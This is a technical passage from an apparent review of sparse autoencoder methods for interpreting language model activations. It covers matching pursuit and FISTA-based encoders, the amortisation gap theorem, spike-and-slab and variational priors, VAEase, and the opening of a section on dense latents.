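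MP-SAE can also use more latents at inference than in training. In the language-model test, all the autoencoders were trained with an L0 of 100. When they used more than 100 latents at inference, TopK's error rose sharply, while MP-SAE's kept falling. The pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.9 shows how this can happen. If a TopK encoder uses the atoms themselves as its weights, both pre-activations are 1.9. Keeping one leaves a squared error of 0.19, but keeping both raises it to 3.08, because the code counts the shared direction twice. Matching pursuit gives the second atom a coefficient of only 0.19, and the error falls to 0.15. At early checkpoints, however, MP-SAE's error stopped improving with extra latents, so the benefit also depends on training.

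On handwritten digits, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* found that MP-SAE builds images from coarse to fine. With 1,000 atoms and 10 steps per image, the early steps tended to choose atoms that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes. With L0 fixed at 10, MP-SAE's reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, while that of the single-pass autoencoders levelled off.

The results on a larger language model were less encouraging. Chanin's *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs* trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 300 million tokens, and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka models at L0 values of about 85 and 265. The MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best at both L0 values. But they did clearly worse on more than 140 sparse probing tasks, whether the classifier could use one latent or 16, and they had much more feature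 absorption.

This contradicts the tree experiment, perhaps because the solver there could continue until it had explained almost everything. On Gemma, it stopped with a sizeable residual, so absorption could lower the error by freeing a step for another atom, as it does with TopK. Chanin similarly suggests that a more expressive encoder is better at using absorption to improve reconstruction.

Training an MP-SAE took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, versus about 2 for a standard autoencoder. Without limits on the number of steps, it could take over 100 hours. Running exactly 85 steps for every token was more than three times as fast as the adaptive version and reconstructed slightly better. None of the MP-SAEs had dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss. Chanin cautions that the analysis isn't rigorous, but recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU as the first choice for interpretability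 work. Vafaii and colleagues likewise describe the results of iterative inference on language models as mixed.

### Replacing the encoder after training

Inference-time optimisation uses a solver only after training. It keeps the dictionary of a trained sparse autoencoder but replaces the encoder with a solver, which computes a new code for each activation. Lewis Smith tried this in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, published in April 2024, when most sparse autoencoders still used ReLU and an L1 penalty. He chose gradient pursuit as the solver because it runs well on graphics processors.

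Smith took dictionaries trained with different L1 penalties on a one-layer language model and used gradient pursuit to compute new codes at a range of L0 values. He measured how much of the model's predictive performance remained when the reconstructions replaced its activations. At the same L0, gradient pursuit generally preserved much more performance than the original encoders. A random dictionary did very badly with the same solver, so the result depended on the learned atoms.

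The best dictionary came from an autoencoder with an L0 of 99, and it beat those from sparser autoencoders even when the solver used only a few atoms. To check this without gradient pursuit, Smith kept only the largest coefficients from the ordinary encoder. With 20 coefficients kept, a dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than one trained at an L0 of 20. Results on larger models were similar. *Sparse but Wrong* later gave a likely reason, which is that training at a low L0 mixes features within atoms, and changing the solver afterwards can't separate them.

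The team also tried two simpler corrections for shrinkage, rescaling the encoder's coefficients and refitting the coefficients of its $k$ largest latents. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, so it seems to have chosen better latents as well as undoing shrinkage. For one interpretable latent, gradient pursuit and the encoder agreed closely on strong activations but hardly at all on weak ones. The comparison at equal L0 may still have favoured gradient pursuit, because ReLU encoders produce many tiny coefficients that raise L0 without improving the reconstruction much.

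Smith looked at a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability, but he didn't recommend replacing encoders without a closer study. He also discussed Anthropic's concern that a strong solver, if used to learn the dictionary itself, might find directions that the language model never uses, because the model probably doesn't run an iterative algorithm to read its own features. Keeping a dictionary learned with an ordinary encoder reduces this risk.

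The gain was smaller on later autoencoders. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) ran gradient pursuit on Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping each activation's L0 the same as with the original encoder. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%. These autoencoders used JumpReLU, which already avoids most shrinkage, so the solver had less to correct.

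*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared orthogonal matching pursuit with NIHT and CoSaMP, two algorithms that revise several atoms at once, on trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms. Orthogonal matching pursuit appeared to work better on activations that no code of the chosen sparsity could reproduce exactly.

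## What a single-pass encoder misses

An encoder computes all its coefficients at once, so it can't adjust each latent's coefficient for what the others explain. A solver can, but this only helps if the activation determines the code. If several equally sparse codes fit, the solver can't identify the correct one either.

### When an activation determines its code

Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients, give the same activation. Then $D$ maps their difference, which has at most $2k$ non-zero coefficients, to zero. So if every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent, no two such codes can give the same activation.

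Independence is a weak guarantee, because a little noise can make two nearly dependent sets of atoms indistinguishable. The restricted isometry property (RIP), which already came up with ISTA, adds a margin. In symbols, it requires some $\delta<1$ for which

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|_2^2\ \le\ \|Dz\|_2^2\ \le\ (1+\delta)\,\|z\|_2^2$$

holds for every code $z$ with up to $2k$ non-zero coefficients. If $\delta$ is small enough, L1 minimisation finds the right code, so nobody has to search through all possible supports.

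Random dictionaries have this property with high probability when $d\ge C\,k\ln(m/k)$ for some constant $C$. Reading the features with a linear map takes many more dimensions, on the order of $k^2\ln(m/k)/\ln k$. Taking both constants as 1, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a million features with 100 active at once need about 920 dimensions to meet the first requirement and about 20,000 to meet the second. In their simulations, a solver that knew the dictionary succeeded once $C$ reached about 2, which would raise the 920 to about 1,840. Activations with 4,096 dimensions would then be large enough to represent these features, but only a nonlinear method could read them.

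Certifying the RIP is NP-hard, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* points out, so nobody can check it for a learned dictionary of realistic size. The RIP also fails easily. A single pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.9 forces $\delta$ to at least 0.9, because the difference of the two atoms has a squared length of 0.2 while its code has a squared length of 2.

### The amortisation gap theorem

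O'Neill and colleagues prove that a linear map followed by a ReLU cannot recover all sparse codes, even when the dictionary meets these conditions. The core of the proof is short. Take non-negative codes with at most $k\ge2$ active latents, and ignore the encoder's offsets for the moment. The pre-activations are

$$W_e x = W_e D z = Mz .$$

The matrix $M$ has $m$ rows and $m$ columns, but its rank is at most $d$, because everything passes through the $d$-dimensional activation.

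For the encoder to return the true code, the pre-activation of every active latent must equal its coefficient. When only feature $i$ is active, at strength 1, this means $M_{ii}=1$. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active at strength 1, it means $M_{ii}+M_{ij}=1$, so $M_{ij}=0$. The same holds for every pair, so $M$ must be the identity matrix, which has rank $m$. This is impossible because $M$ has rank at most $d$, and $m>d$. An offset doesn't help, because it would have to be zero for the pre-activation to match the coefficient at two different strengths.

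The argument depends only on the values of active latents. In JumpReLU, TopK and Gated encoders, each active latent's value is also a linear function of the activation plus a constant, so the same contradiction rules out exact recovery.

With the three atoms at 120 degrees, a single-pass ReLU encoder cannot give every activation its correct code. The activation $(0,\,1.732)$ has the code $(1,2,0)$, and its mirror image $(0,\,-1.732)$ has the code $(1,0,2)$, so latent 1 must fire at strength 1 on both. A ReLU latent's pre-activation at the midpoint of two activations is the average of its pre-activations at the two points. The midpoint here is the origin, so latent 1 would also fire at strength 1 there, where the true code is zero.

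One hidden layer solves this case. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two entries of the activation, the correct coefficient is

$$z_1=\max\!\Big(x_1+\frac{|x_2|}{\sqrt3},\ 0\Big),$$

and a hidden layer can compute $|x_2|$ as the sum of $\max(x_2,0)$ and $\max(-x_2,0)$.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, but the rank of $M$ allows an estimate. If the diagonal entries are all 1, the squares of all the entries must add up to at least $m^2/d$. The root-mean-square entry off the diagonal is then at least

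$$\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}},$$

or about 0.036 for 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions. An entry off the diagonal is the amount that one feature of strength 1 leaks into another latent. If the leaks have random signs, 16 active features disturb a typical pre-activation by about 0.14, and 200 disturb it by about 0.5. A single pass is thus much less harmful at an L0 of 16 than at an L0 of 200.

### Typical codes and worst-case codes

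The theorem requires exact recovery of every code with up to $k$ active features, so it is compatible with earlier results by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019) showing that ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues explain that those results assume encoder weights that start close to the true dictionary and codes drawn from a suitable random distribution. The results also guarantee recovery only with high probability, and the recovery is often only approximate.

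A single-pass encoder can often achieve the weaker aim of finding the right support. If the encoder uses the atoms as its weights, five features are active, the strongest has strength 1, and overlaps are at most 0.05, then interference adds at most 0.25 to an inactive latent's pre-activation and subtracts at most 0.2 from an active one's. One threshold therefore separates active from inactive latents if every active feature has a strength above 0.45, so a single pass mainly risks missing weak features. Orthogonal matching pursuit has no such limit, because it removes strong features before selecting weak ones.

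An encoder can also reduce its errors by learning which features occur together. It can't make every leak zero, but it can shift the leaks onto pairs that never fire together in training. This works until a new combination appears. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by letting one feature occur only with the first half of the other features in training and only with the second half in the test. The autoencoders' codes got worse on the new combinations. FISTA with the true dictionary did about equally well on the familiar and new combinations, and a classifier on its codes detected the feature at high strength with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 features.

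### Experiments with stronger encoders

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active in each sample. Their main score, the mean correlation coefficient, is the average absolute correlation between each latent's coefficients and those of the one true feature it is paired with.

They first trained encoders directly on the true codes, which ruled out the dictionary and the sparsity penalty as sources of error. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. The difference was slightly bigger at a larger scale, with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. When they supplied the true dictionary instead of the codes, the hidden layer raised the score by nearly 10%, and optimising each code at inference time did best.

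Autoencoders normally have to learn both the codes and the dictionary. In this setting, sparse coding, which also optimises every code during training, beat all the encoders by more than 10% in correlation with the true codes. Sparse coding and the encoder with a hidden layer both learned dictionaries about 10% better than the standard autoencoder's. Sparse coding led in nearly every combination of features, dimensions and active features, and its lead was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that the codes can be recovered. When feature frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, all methods recovered the codes less well and the lead shrank.

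These experiments used a plain gradient solver, which left many tiny nonzero coefficients. Least angle regression, an established algorithm for L1 problems, did considerably better, so the main figures probably understate how well sparse coding can perform.

The test on a real model used layer 9 of GPT-2 small, with 406 million tokens and 16,896 latents. The iterative method was a locally competitive algorithm with 100 steps per batch. To score interpretability, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent from the examples that activated it most strongly, and a second instance used the explanation to predict where the latent would fire.

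| Encoder | Normalised error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one layer | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Two layers | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The two-layer encoder reconstructed better than the standard one with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to explain. But its hidden layer of 8,448 units gives it about 11.5 times as many weights, so running it takes about as much compute as a dozen passes through the standard encoder.

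The iterative result is less informative, because O'Neill and colleagues hadn't optimised the solver for this scale and suspect that poor training explains its low score. Its L0 of 18.6 also depends on discarding coefficients below $10^{-5}$, since none was exactly zero. Because that L0 is roughly half that of the other models, the error and the meaning of the latents might differ for reasons unrelated to the encoder. O'Neill and colleagues also couldn't explain why the two-layer encoder did so well, and their scores used only each latent's strongest activations, where latents tend to look most interpretable.

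### The gap with TopK and JumpReLU

O'Neill and colleagues left the newer activation rules for later work, but there is no obvious reason to expect these rules to close the gap. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each amount to a single step of the same kind of algorithm under different penalties. Switching between them changes the penalty but not the number of steps.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared encoders with FISTA on the same trained dictionaries. The synthetic activations had 768 dimensions and about 60 active features out of a total of 3,072 to 12,288, with a million samples per setting. The dictionary score is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms and true features.

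| Rule | Features | Dictionary score | Code correlation, encoder | Code correlation, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

With a nearly correct dictionary, FISTA closed about 60% of the gap between TopK's correlation and a perfect one, and 85% of ReLU's gap, but with a wrong dictionary it closed almost none of either. All of these settings meet the condition $d\ge2k\ln(m/k)$, so a solver with the true dictionary should have succeeded in each.

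A small gain from a solver can therefore mean either that the encoder was already good or that the dictionary was too poor for any solver to help. Either could explain the small gain from gradient pursuit on Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who also tested JumpReLU, blame the dictionary. With 5,000 features and ten active per sample, JumpReLU fired about 300 latents, of which only 0.5% were correct. TopK fired the right number, but only 3% were correct. Running FISTA on the learned dictionaries didn't help. But there were only 5,000 training samples, so each feature appeared in about ten. At smaller sizes, the JumpReLU and ReLU models also fired about 90% of their latents, so this is weak evidence about well-tuned JumpReLU models.

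Their results for TopK with 100 features look more like Choi and colleagues' first rows. TopK's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true features, and FISTA on that dictionary reached a code correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. In a separate test at the same size, TopK's own codes levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even on familiar combinations and with up to 100,000 samples, so the encoder was the main problem here.

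Poor codes can also produce a poor dictionary, because training uses the encoder's codes to update the atoms. Choi and colleagues therefore train with FISTA from the start. They then refit the active coefficients without the sparsity penalty to undo shrinkage, and discourage atoms that fire together from becoming too similar. This recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 of their settings, including the largest. Barin-Pacela and colleagues had also used FISTA during training, but with 5,000 features their atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. They used far fewer samples, which may explain the difference, though Choi and colleagues' refitting and similarity penalty could also matter.

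The measured benefit is smaller on real models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text datasets on codes from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with dictionary learning by FISTA, 94.6% with TopK and 95.6% with the raw activations. The FISTA model had its own dictionary, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain over TopK came from better inference.

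### Readout scaling

A dictionary can also be wrong because of the coordinates in which training measures error. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies this near a model's output, where a linear map called the readout turns an activation into one score per possible output. The readout amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction contributes 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second.

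Scaling also changes the angles between atoms. The directions $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ are perpendicular. If we stretch the first coordinate by a factor of 100, their cosine similarity becomes 0.9998, and a dictionary that contains both stretched directions badly violates the RIP. They would be as hard to separate with a solver as with an encoder.

Xiao and Wilson removed the unequal scaling without discarding any information about the output scores, then trained the same type of TopK autoencoder on the scaled and unscaled versions. When the synthetic features came from the unscaled space, removing the scaling raised the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. A second experiment with the same readout showed that the benefit depended on where the features came from. Removing the scaling raised the score from 0.503 to 0.836 for features that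 were sparse in the unscaled space, but lowered it from 0.836 to 0.482 for features that were sparse in the scaled space.

Nobody knows which space is right for a language model. On three models, autoencoders trained without the scaling reconstructed the unscaled activations better in all 18 settings, and those trained on the output scores reconstructed the scores better in 17. Each kind did best on roughly the error it was trained to reduce, so neither result shows which features are better. The encoder type stayed the same throughout, so these differences don't measure the amortisation gap, but someone comparing autoencoders trained in different coordinates could easily mistake them for it.

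### Would the network use what a stronger encoder finds?

Interpretability researchers have kept encoders simple partly because of Anthropic's concern that a strong solver may find directions the model never uses. Later layers process an activation with linear maps and simple nonlinearities, so they may be unable to extract a feature that takes a hundred rounds of optimisation to find.

O'Neill and colleagues find this restriction excessive, because an activation results from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. They also cite the high F1 scores of their two-layer encoder. They note that a complex encoder can keep a linear decoder, so researchers can still steer a model by adding atoms to its activations.

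Their point about how activations arise doesn't quite answer the objection, which is about how later layers read them. A stronger reply is that the feed-forward block in a transformer layer has a hidden layer, so it could compute the $|x_2|$ in the three-atom example and the next layer could use the result. The objection is therefore weak against a two-layer encoder, but stronger against a solver that runs for a hundred steps.

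The recovery conditions suggest that the amortisation gap could be large. With a million features, 4,096 dimensions and both constants set to 1, a linear map can read about 38 active features at a time, and a solver about 545. But if a model reads its features in one step, it has to keep interference low enough for one step to work, so a single-pass encoder should miss little. A large gap would matter for understanding the model only if the model reads features over several layers.

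High interpretability scores can't settle this, because a latent can have a clear description even if the model never uses it. A lower loss can't settle it either, because a more flexible encoder has more ways to fit the interference between overlapping features. In tests on synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* found that matching pursuit autoencoders exploited this interference to reconstruct better without learning the true features.

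Interventions on the model are more informative. Vafaii and colleagues cite experiments by Sun and colleagues (2026) on Pythia-160M, in which optimising codes partly or entirely per activation made latents more selective for chosen concepts. This optimisation also generally gave higher scores when the researchers changed latents and examined the model's output text. In the same work, an encoder that processes latents in groups eliminated dead latents on Gemma but did worse than a standard autoencoder on the concept tests.

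## Estimating a distribution over codes

Encoders and solvers return one code per activation, without showing how well other codes would explain it. When two atoms are similar, several supports may explain an activation almost equally well, but the returned code includes only the slightly better one.

### Two atoms, four supports

Take two atoms of length 1 with an inner product of 0.9, and an activation in their plane whose inner products with them are 2 and 1.9. Atom 1 alone leaves 1% of the squared length unexplained, and atom 2 alone leaves 11%. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, each latent fires with probability 0.1, and the coefficient of a firing latent comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. Bayes' rule then gives:

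| Support | Posterior probability | Average code with this support |
|---|---|---|
| Neither atom | 1% | (0, 0) |
| Atom 1 | 64% | (1.88, 0) |
| Atom 2 | 31% | (0, 1.79) |
| Both atoms | 4% | (1.30, 0.69) |

A method that reports only the best support returns atom 1 and hides a 31% chance that the activation contains atom 2 instead.

Two summaries keep more of this information. The posterior probability of firing is the total probability of the supports that include a given latent, here 68% for latent 1 and 35% for latent 2. The posterior mean is the probability-weighted average of all codes, here (1.26, 0.58). It uses both atoms, although the probability that both are active is only 4%. The firing probabilities are the better guide for deciding which features are present.

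### Separate control of firing and strength

This example uses a spike-and-slab prior, in which each coefficient is $z_i = h_i a_i$. Here $h_i$ is 1 with probability $\pi_i$ and 0 otherwise (the spike), and $a_i$ comes from a Gaussian (the slab). Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke (2012), in *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, compare this prior to a piano, where a key is either pressed or not, and a pressed key can sound loud or soft. Codes drawn from it contain exact zeros, unlike those drawn from a Laplace prior.

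For one atom, a slab with mean 0 and variance $v$, and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the log odds that the latent fires are

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;-\;\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{v}{\sigma^2}\Big)\;+\;\frac{v\,y^2}{2\sigma^2(\sigma^2+v)} .$$

If it fires, its expected coefficient is $y\,v/(v+\sigma^2)$. With the numbers above, firing becomes more likely than not once $y$ exceeds 1.39, and the expected coefficient is $0.94y$. Lowering $\pi$ to 0.01 raises the threshold to 1.79 but leaves the factor of 0.94 unchanged. An L1 penalty would have to subtract another 0.40 from every active coefficient to raise its threshold by the same amount.

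### Why the posterior has several modes

A spike-and-slab prior can give the posterior separate peaks, unlike a Laplace prior, whose L1 loss is convex. The peaks can be separate because the code halfway between "atom 1 alone" and "atom 2 alone" uses both atoms, which is improbable. Each support contributes its own Gaussian to the posterior, and $m$ latents have $2^m$ supports. Sheikh and colleagues conclude that neither a MAP estimate nor a single Gaussian fitted around one peak describes such a posterior well.

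Summing over $2^m$ supports is impossible for a large dictionary. Variational methods instead choose a simpler distribution $q(z)$ and maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the activation:

$$\ln p(x)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_q\big[\ln p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when codes drawn from $q$ reconstruct the activation well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ departs from the prior. The two sides of the bound differ by the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, so raising the bound for a fixed dictionary brings $q$ closer to that posterior. Training can also raise the bound by adjusting the dictionary.

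Sheikh and colleagues restrict $q$ to a short list of supports. Their algorithm scores each latent by how probable the activation would be if that latent fired alone, and keeps the few with the highest scores as candidates. It then lists every combination of candidates up to a maximum size, adds all supports with a single latent, and computes the exact posterior over this list. The algorithm alternates these steps with updates to the dictionary, the firing probabilities and the noise, a scheme called expectation maximisation (EM). If the list holds a share $Q$ of the posterior probability, the gap in the bound is $-\ln Q$. In the two-atom example, dropping the support with both atoms keeps 96% of the probability and leaves a gap of 0.04. In tests with 10 or 12 latents, where Sheikh and colleagues could compute the full posterior, the lists held over 99% of the probability on average.

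Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, instead approximated the posterior by treating the latents as independent, each with its own firing probability and strength. Each update computes a latent's values from the part of the input that the other latents don't explain. Similar latents therefore compete, and usually only one stays active. To run on graphics processors, their version updates all latents at once. It takes only part of each step, because full steps can make competing latents overshoot and grow without limit.

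An approximation that treats the latents as independent can't represent "one or the other, but not both". In the two-atom example, this kind of procedure, updating the latents in turn, converges to firing probabilities of 98% and 3% if it starts with latent 1, and 4% and 96% if it starts with latent 2. The exact values are 68% and 35%, so the approximation picks one mode and gives it far too much probability.

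Approximating the posterior as independent also biases the learned atoms towards right angles, because perpendicular atoms make the true posterior closer to independent. When Sheikh and colleagues mixed recorded signals along increasingly non-perpendicular directions, truncated EM recovered the directions more accurately than an independent approximation on two of three datasets and equally well on the third. When removing noise from a photograph, truncated EM had 6% less squared error than the independent approximation at the highest noise level but 12% more at the lowest. The independent approximation stopped improving at 64 latents, perhaps because larger dictionaries need atoms that overlap more.

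### Evidence for the spike-and-slab prior

Sheikh and colleagues also compared their model with two L1 methods on separating mixed signals. Their model recovered the directions better in seven of eight settings. Inference was exact in these tests, so the advantage probably comes from the prior. However, the tests used at most ten atoms, and never more atoms than dimensions.

Goodfellow and colleagues worked closer to the scale of sparse autoencoders, with over 8,000 latents on colour images of 3,072 numbers. For classification, they used 1,600 latents on small image patches and gave the firing probabilities to a linear classifier. With 100 object classes and few labels per class, accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 48.7% for the best L1 version. With ten classes and many labels per class, the two were about equal (78.3% and 78.8%). The gain with few labels could come from the prior, the approximate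 posterior, or the use of probabilities instead of coefficients, since all three changed together.

Truncated EM would be hard to apply to a language model. With 32 candidates per activation, there are about 600 million supports with exactly 16 active latents, and each needs its own Gaussian calculation. The independent approximation scales much better, but it still takes around 20 rounds of updates per activation.

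### Sampling in front of TopK

A variational autoencoder replaces these rounds with an encoder that outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each latent. Training draws a random code from these Gaussians and decodes it. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a version that applies TopK to the random code and minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

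The noise was meant to limit how much information each latent carries. Fine distinctions between near-duplicate latents should then disappear first, leaving more general features.

Public implementations fix every $\sigma_i$ at 1 and don't sample. The KL term then reduces to $\tfrac12\|\mu\|_2^2$, so the model is a TopK autoencoder with an L2 penalty. Baker and Li confirmed this in training. After they matched five implementation details, such as the initial size of the decoder weights, the two models' explained variance differed by only 0.0003, with 13 random seeds each. Before the matching, these details alone produced clear differences that someone could easily have credited to the variational method. The L2 penalty also doesn't favour general features, since it is $c^2/2$ for one latent with coefficient $c$ but only $c^2/4$ in total for two latents with the same atom and coefficients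 of $c/2$.

Plain TopK explained a fraction 0.900 of the variance. With sampling on and $\sigma_i$ learned, this fell to 0.329 even at the smallest KL weight tested ($\lambda = 0.00005$), and removing the KL term raised it only to 0.351. The same code without sampling reached 0.889 at a KL weight 10,000 times larger, so most of the drop came from the sampling noise.

TopK depends on the order of the pre-activations, and many of them lie close together near the cutoff. In a trained TopK model without noise, the median gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was 0.0001. The smallest noise that the variational model allowed was about 0.05, which makes the choice between these two latents essentially random. Swapping them would do little harm, but the noise also changed the selection far beyond the cutoff. In a model with noise of about 0.22, 71% of the selected latents lay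 outside the top 256 means, and 24% had a mean of exactly zero. Latents with mean zero can be selected because this version of TopK ranks samples by absolute value, and their samples exceed 0.22 in absolute value about a third of the time.

To measure the effect, Baker and Li ran the same token through a model twice and divided the number of latents selected both times by the number selected at least once. This ratio is 1 for identical selections and 0.067 for random ones. It was 0.109 for the model with noise of 0.22, so the two passes shared about 50 of the 256 latents each selected, compared with 32 by chance.

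| Noise | TopK, variance explained | TopK, overlap | JumpReLU, variance explained | JumpReLU, overlap | JumpReLU, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.900 | 1 | 0.921 | 1 | 270 |
| 0.05 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.785 | 0.709 | 270 |
| 0.14 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 0.707 | 0.719 | 268 |
| 0.22 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 0.635 | 0.553 | 331 |
| 0.61 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0.340 | 0.263 | 122 |

BatchTopK followed the same pattern as TopK. JumpReLU's support was much more stable at low noise, but its L0 drifted from the target of 256 at high noise. Where L0 stayed near the target, more noise still worsened reconstruction but barely changed the overlap. Unstable supports therefore can't fully explain JumpReLU's loss in reconstruction quality, and noise in the sizes of the kept coefficients is a likely cause of the rest.

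All these models had 2,048 latents and an L0 of about 256, and they used activations from a one-layer language model. About an eighth of the dictionary was active on each token, so many pre-activations were close to the cutoff. With 16 active latents, the gaps between pre-activations there might be wider and the supports more stable.

The prior was also not sparse, because a standard Gaussian puts no special weight on zero. Its KL term pushes the standard deviation of the noise on every unused latent towards 1, which is more than enough to disrupt TopK. Adding noise before the selection is also only one possible design. Baker and Li suggest relaxed gates, which make the choice of latents random but still trainable by gradient descent, with a separate path for the latents' sizes. They did not test this, so the result is evidence against one combination of prior and noise placement, not against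 posterior inference in general.

### VAEase

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Gaussian prior but uses the noise level as a gate. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, an unused latent has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. If its atom has length 1, this noise adds about 1 to the squared error. A linear decoder can avoid this error only by shrinking the atom to zero, which switches the latent off for every input. The model therefore tends to use the same latents for all activations, whereas a sparse code should use different latents for different activations.

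Their model, VAEase, multiplies each random coefficient $z_i$ by one minus its standard deviation before decoding:

$$\tilde z_i=(1-\sigma_i)\,z_i .$$

A latent with $\sigma_i=1$ contributes nothing, whatever its random value, while one with $\sigma_i=0.05$ keeps 95% of its value. The encoder computes $\sigma_i$ deterministically from the activation, so repeated passes give the same gates, whereas noise can change which latents TopK selects.

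VAEase also needs no hand-tuned $\lambda$. It learns the variance $\gamma$ of the reconstruction error, and multiplying the negative bound by $\gamma$ shows that this variance takes the place of $\lambda$:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_q\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}+\tfrac{d}{2}\,\gamma\ln\gamma+\text{terms without }q .$$

In the unmultiplied bound, a large $\gamma$ reduces the penalty on errors but adds $\tfrac d2\ln\gamma$ to the loss. This trade-off prevents $\gamma$ from taking an arbitrary value during training, which the ordinary sparse-autoencoder loss does not do.

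Lu and colleagues tested it on about 2.1 million activations with 512 dimensions from a Pythia language model:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Log penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had 12% less error than TopK with a quarter fewer active latents. However, these counts aren't quite L0, because for most methods Lu and colleagues used a cutoff computed from the data to separate active from inactive latents, which may exclude weak non-zero coefficients. They also didn't examine whether the latents were interpretable, and atoms that mix features can lower error at a given sparsity.

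The main theorem supporting VAEase applies to a different kind of data, in which activations lie on several smooth surfaces. It shows that the best solution represents each activation with as many latents as its surface has dimensions. But it requires at least as many latents as the surfaces have dimensions in total. In superposition, every combination of features spans its own subspace. If any three of 100 features can be active, there are 161,700 three-dimensional subspaces, so the theorem would require at least 485,100 latents for only 100 features.

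### Priors with a preference for zero

Neither VAEase nor Baker and Li's model has a prior that favours inactive latents. Baker and Li mention the spike-and-slab prior as another option they haven't tried. Solomon and colleagues used one in vsPAIR, but they tested it on image reconstruction and simple synthetic signals, not on language model activations.

Vafaii and colleagues use latents that are either on or off, with a prior probability $p$ of being on. In this model, $\lambda$ again weights the KL term. Starting from the prior, a long enough update makes a latent more likely on than off when the evidence from the reconstruction exceeds

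$$\lambda\ln\frac{1-p}{p},$$

after allowing for what the other latents explain. At $\lambda=1$, this threshold is 4.6 for $p=0.01$ and 6.9 for $p=0.001$. The prior thus controls sparsity directly, without shrinking a coefficient. But an on-or-off latent can't represent how strongly a feature is present, which the slab in a spike-and-slab prior can.

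## Finding the parts of activations that are not sparse

A sparse prior assumes that each feature is absent from most tokens. But some information in a language model's activations, such as position in the text, is present at every token. A sparse autoencoder has to represent this information with the same kind of latent as everything else, so it often learns dense latents, which fire on a large share of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

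### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

A dense latent may reflect a dense signal in the activations, or training may have produced it for some other reason. Sun and colleagues separated these explanations with an experiment that works for any layer of any model:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder and plot how often each latent fires on a large sample of text.
2. Collect the atoms of the dense latents and compute an orthonormal basis $Q$ of the subspace they span.
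3. Remove this subspace from every activation, $x' = x - QQ^\top x$, and train a new autoencoder with the same settings.
4. As a control, repeat steps 2 and 3 with an equally large set of latents that aren't dense.
5. Compare the firing frequencies in all three autoencoders.

If the training procedure creates dense latents regardless of the data, the autoencoder from step 3 should have about as many as the original. If dense latents depend on the subspace, they should disappear in step 3 but not in the control.

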